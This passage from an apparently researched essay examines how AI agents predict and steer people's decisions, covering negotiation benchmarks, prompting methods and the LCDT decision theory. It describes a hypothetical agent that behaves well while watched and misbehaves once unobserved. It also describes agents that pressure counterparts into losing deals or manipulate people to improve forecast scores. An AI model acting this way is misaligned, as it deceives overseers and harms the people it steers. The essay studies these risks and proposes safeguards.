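*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) uses a scoring rule that avoids this flaw. A seller's score is its profit as a fraction of the largest profit it could have made. If the cost is $60 and the list price is $100, selling at $80 scores half the maximum. Walking away scores less than any profitable deal but more than a deal at a loss. The seller therefore has reason both to refuse a bad offer and to avoid driving away a good buyer.

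Reinforcement learning can produce a much stronger negotiator. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer by having it bargain with a language-model seller over a wide range of real products. The buyer began naively, then learned to open with very low offers, and for a time its negotiations ended in deadlock. It then learned to persuade. By the end it was winning more of the gains than leading models over ten times its size, and it still did well against stronger or openly hostile sellers it hadn't met in training.

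We would expect this deadlock from a buyer that has learned to ask for more but hasn't yet learned how often sellers refuse. But none of these experiments recorded the models' stated chances of agreement, so they can't show whether the models learned to forecast refusals or just found offers that worked. The other side was also always a language model, so a model trained this way may have learned how GPT-4.1 reacts to a low offer, which could be quite different from how a person reacts.

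### Asking the model to think about motives or failure

Changing a prompt takes much less work than training a model. A developer could ask the model to list what each party wants before it makes a plan, or to do a premortem, which means imagining that the plan has failed and explaining why. There is little direct evidence that either method reduces assumed compliance, though both sound sensible.

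Premortems do help with other kinds of error. In *SIMMER* (2026), GPT-5.4 made plans for 100 tasks, with and without instructions to foresee failures first. The instructions reduced failures by about 1.5 per plan on average. Irreversible failures fell by 0.18 per plan, from an average of 0.55. These were failures in carrying out a plan, which a model can often foresee from what it knows about the task, but it can't work out from that knowledge whether a particular speaker is free on Thursday.

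*InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had models list possible harms and analyse their consequences before writing an answer. This reduced harmful behaviour by up to 32% compared with simply asking for an answer. Again, the study did not measure forecasts of people's choices.

A second model that criticises the plan may not help if it has no new information. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents committed to actions based on beliefs they rarely checked. Adding a critic didn't fix this, because the critic read the same history as the agent and couldn't check the facts. Most failures came from actions that weren't possible at the time, which a simple query would have revealed. When the uncertainty is about a person, the equivalent check is often to ask them.

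Listing motives has a similar limit. In the forecasting audit, the agent gave too little weight to the climate summit even when it had identified the summit.

Prompts can change how confident a model sounds. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many prompts on forecasting questions. With some, including one that asked for Bayesian reasoning, forecasts were on average 17 to 20 percentage points from 50%, further than with most other prompts. Moving a forecast away from 50% improves it only if it moves toward the correct answer.

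A premortem could easily lower every forecast, including those that were already accurate. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 95% chance that a speaker will accept, and a premortem lowers that to 75%. For a speaker who accepts 60% of the time, the avoidable part of the Brier score falls from 0.1225 to 0.0225. For a speaker who accepts 95% of the time, it rises from 0 to 0.04, and the agent pays for a second speaker it doesn't need. The speaker test could show whether a prompt makes an agent better at telling willing people from unwilling ones or just more pessimistic about everyone.

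### A decision rule that ignores other people's reactions

A more radical proposal is to stop the agent from planning around its influence on people. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* modifies causal decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action it expects to have the best consequences. Under LCDT ("lonely" causal decision theory), the agent first removes from its model every direct effect of its action on other agents' decisions and on its own later ones. It still forecasts what others will do, but assumes that its current action won't change the forecast.

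LCDT is meant to prevent deception. An agent deceives people to change what they decide, so an agent that assumes it can't change anyone's decisions has no reason to deceive. In one of the post's examples, an agent doesn't know whether it is in a test, where an overseer is watching, or in real use. If it misbehaves in the test, it gains 1 point and the overseer stops it. If it behaves well in the test and misbehaves later, it gains 4. An ordinary planner may therefore behave well until nobody is watching. The LCDT agent assumes that nothing it does can affect the overseer, so it expects no benefit from waiting and misbehaves at once, where its developers can see it.

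Assumed compliance treats another person's decision as something the planner can set, while LCDT treats it as something the planner can't even nudge. That makes LCDT a poor rule for merging. Suppose drivers make room for 97% of cars that start to merge and slow down for only 5% of cars that don't. Suppose also that the LCDT car expects to merge one time in ten. It then puts the chance that the next driver will slow down at

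0.1 × 97% + 0.9 × 5% = 14.2%

and sticks to that figure when it considers merging. With the scores from the merging example, it values a merge at about −84 when the true value is 6.7, so it waits. The post accepts that such an agent couldn't even ask a person to open a door, because it would see no point in asking.

A commenter named Joe raised a deeper objection, that the agent's picture of the world no longer makes sense. Suppose the agent considers burning a kite that somebody is flying. It knows that fire destroys kites, but it must also assume that burning this one won't affect what the person does next. It could end up nearly certain that the kite is gone and fairly confident that the person is still steering it left or right. Another commenter replied that the model would still produce an answer, perhaps one in which the person mimes flying a kite, but agreed that a strange model of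 the world could lead to bad decisions.

Evan, who defended LCDT in the discussion, accepted the inconsistency. The agent can still learn how people react, because it ignores their reactions only when it chooses. Evan also said the aim was an agent that never deceives, not one that always behaves well. If it burns kites, it will do so in training, and its developers can correct it.

That reply works only if training includes the situations that matter. An agent that ignores how its actions affect people's choices could do them serious harm for a tiny gain, and developers may not think to test every case. An agent using LCDT also needs a reliable way to tell which parts of its model represent agents. If it represents a person as a network of neurons and doesn't label the network as an agent, LCDT won't stop it from manipulating that person.

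The post's main suggestion is to use LCDT for imitation, by an agent whose only task is to work out what a trusted person or group would do and then do the same. Such an agent doesn't need to influence anyone. The rule is too restrictive for a car, a negotiator or an assistant, whose work is largely getting other people to do things.

### Predicting people and steering them

LCDT is an extreme response to a reasonable worry that making planners better at predicting people could make them more dangerous to those people. A planner that knows when people will refuse may also know what would make them agree, and it could use that knowledge to steer them into decisions they would regret.

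The persuasion experiments give this objection some support, because o3 persuaded more people when it could see what they knew and valued.

Stronger negotiators can also push weaker ones into bad deals. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament between five leading models of 2025. When o3 was the buyer and no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 still sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5%, while a copy of o3 never did. Across all sellers facing o3, the average was 5.0%, compared with no more than 0.4% for any other buyer.

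o3 may have managed this through persistence rather than by understanding the sellers, since it conceded less than any other buyer. It also did well with human targets whose wishes it couldn't see, though it asked them hardly any questions. So a planner that predicts people badly can still steer them, and keeping its forecasts poor would offer little protection.

The two skills also require different information. To decide whether to reserve a second speaker, an agent needs to know only that the first one accepts about 60% of the time, not that the speaker feels guilty about turning people down. An adviser can adjust to an adherence rate without knowing which arguments would frighten a patient into compliance. Developers could give a planner the first kind of information and withhold the second, but not always, because a negotiator has to learn what the other side wants to find a deal that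 is good for both.

The training reward also matters. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained learned to persuade because persuasion brought it better prices. Rewarding accurate forecasts instead isn't safe if the forecaster can also act, because it can improve its score by making people more predictable. With a speaker who is 60% likely to accept, the best possible expected Brier score is 0.24. If the agent pressures the speaker until acceptance is 95% likely, a correct forecast improves the expected score to 0.0475. Putting the speaker off until acceptance is 5% likely gives the same score.

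In a simulation, the tester can remove this incentive by scoring only (f − p)², the squared gap between the forecast and the true rate, which is zero for a correct forecast whatever the true rate is. With real people, nobody knows the true rate, so it would be safer to have one model make the forecasts and another act on them, without rewarding the second for getting a yes. Testers should also record what the counterpart gets out of the plan. In some versions of the speaker test, the first speaker could have a good reason to decline, such as a sick child at home, and the agent would lose points for talking them into coming.
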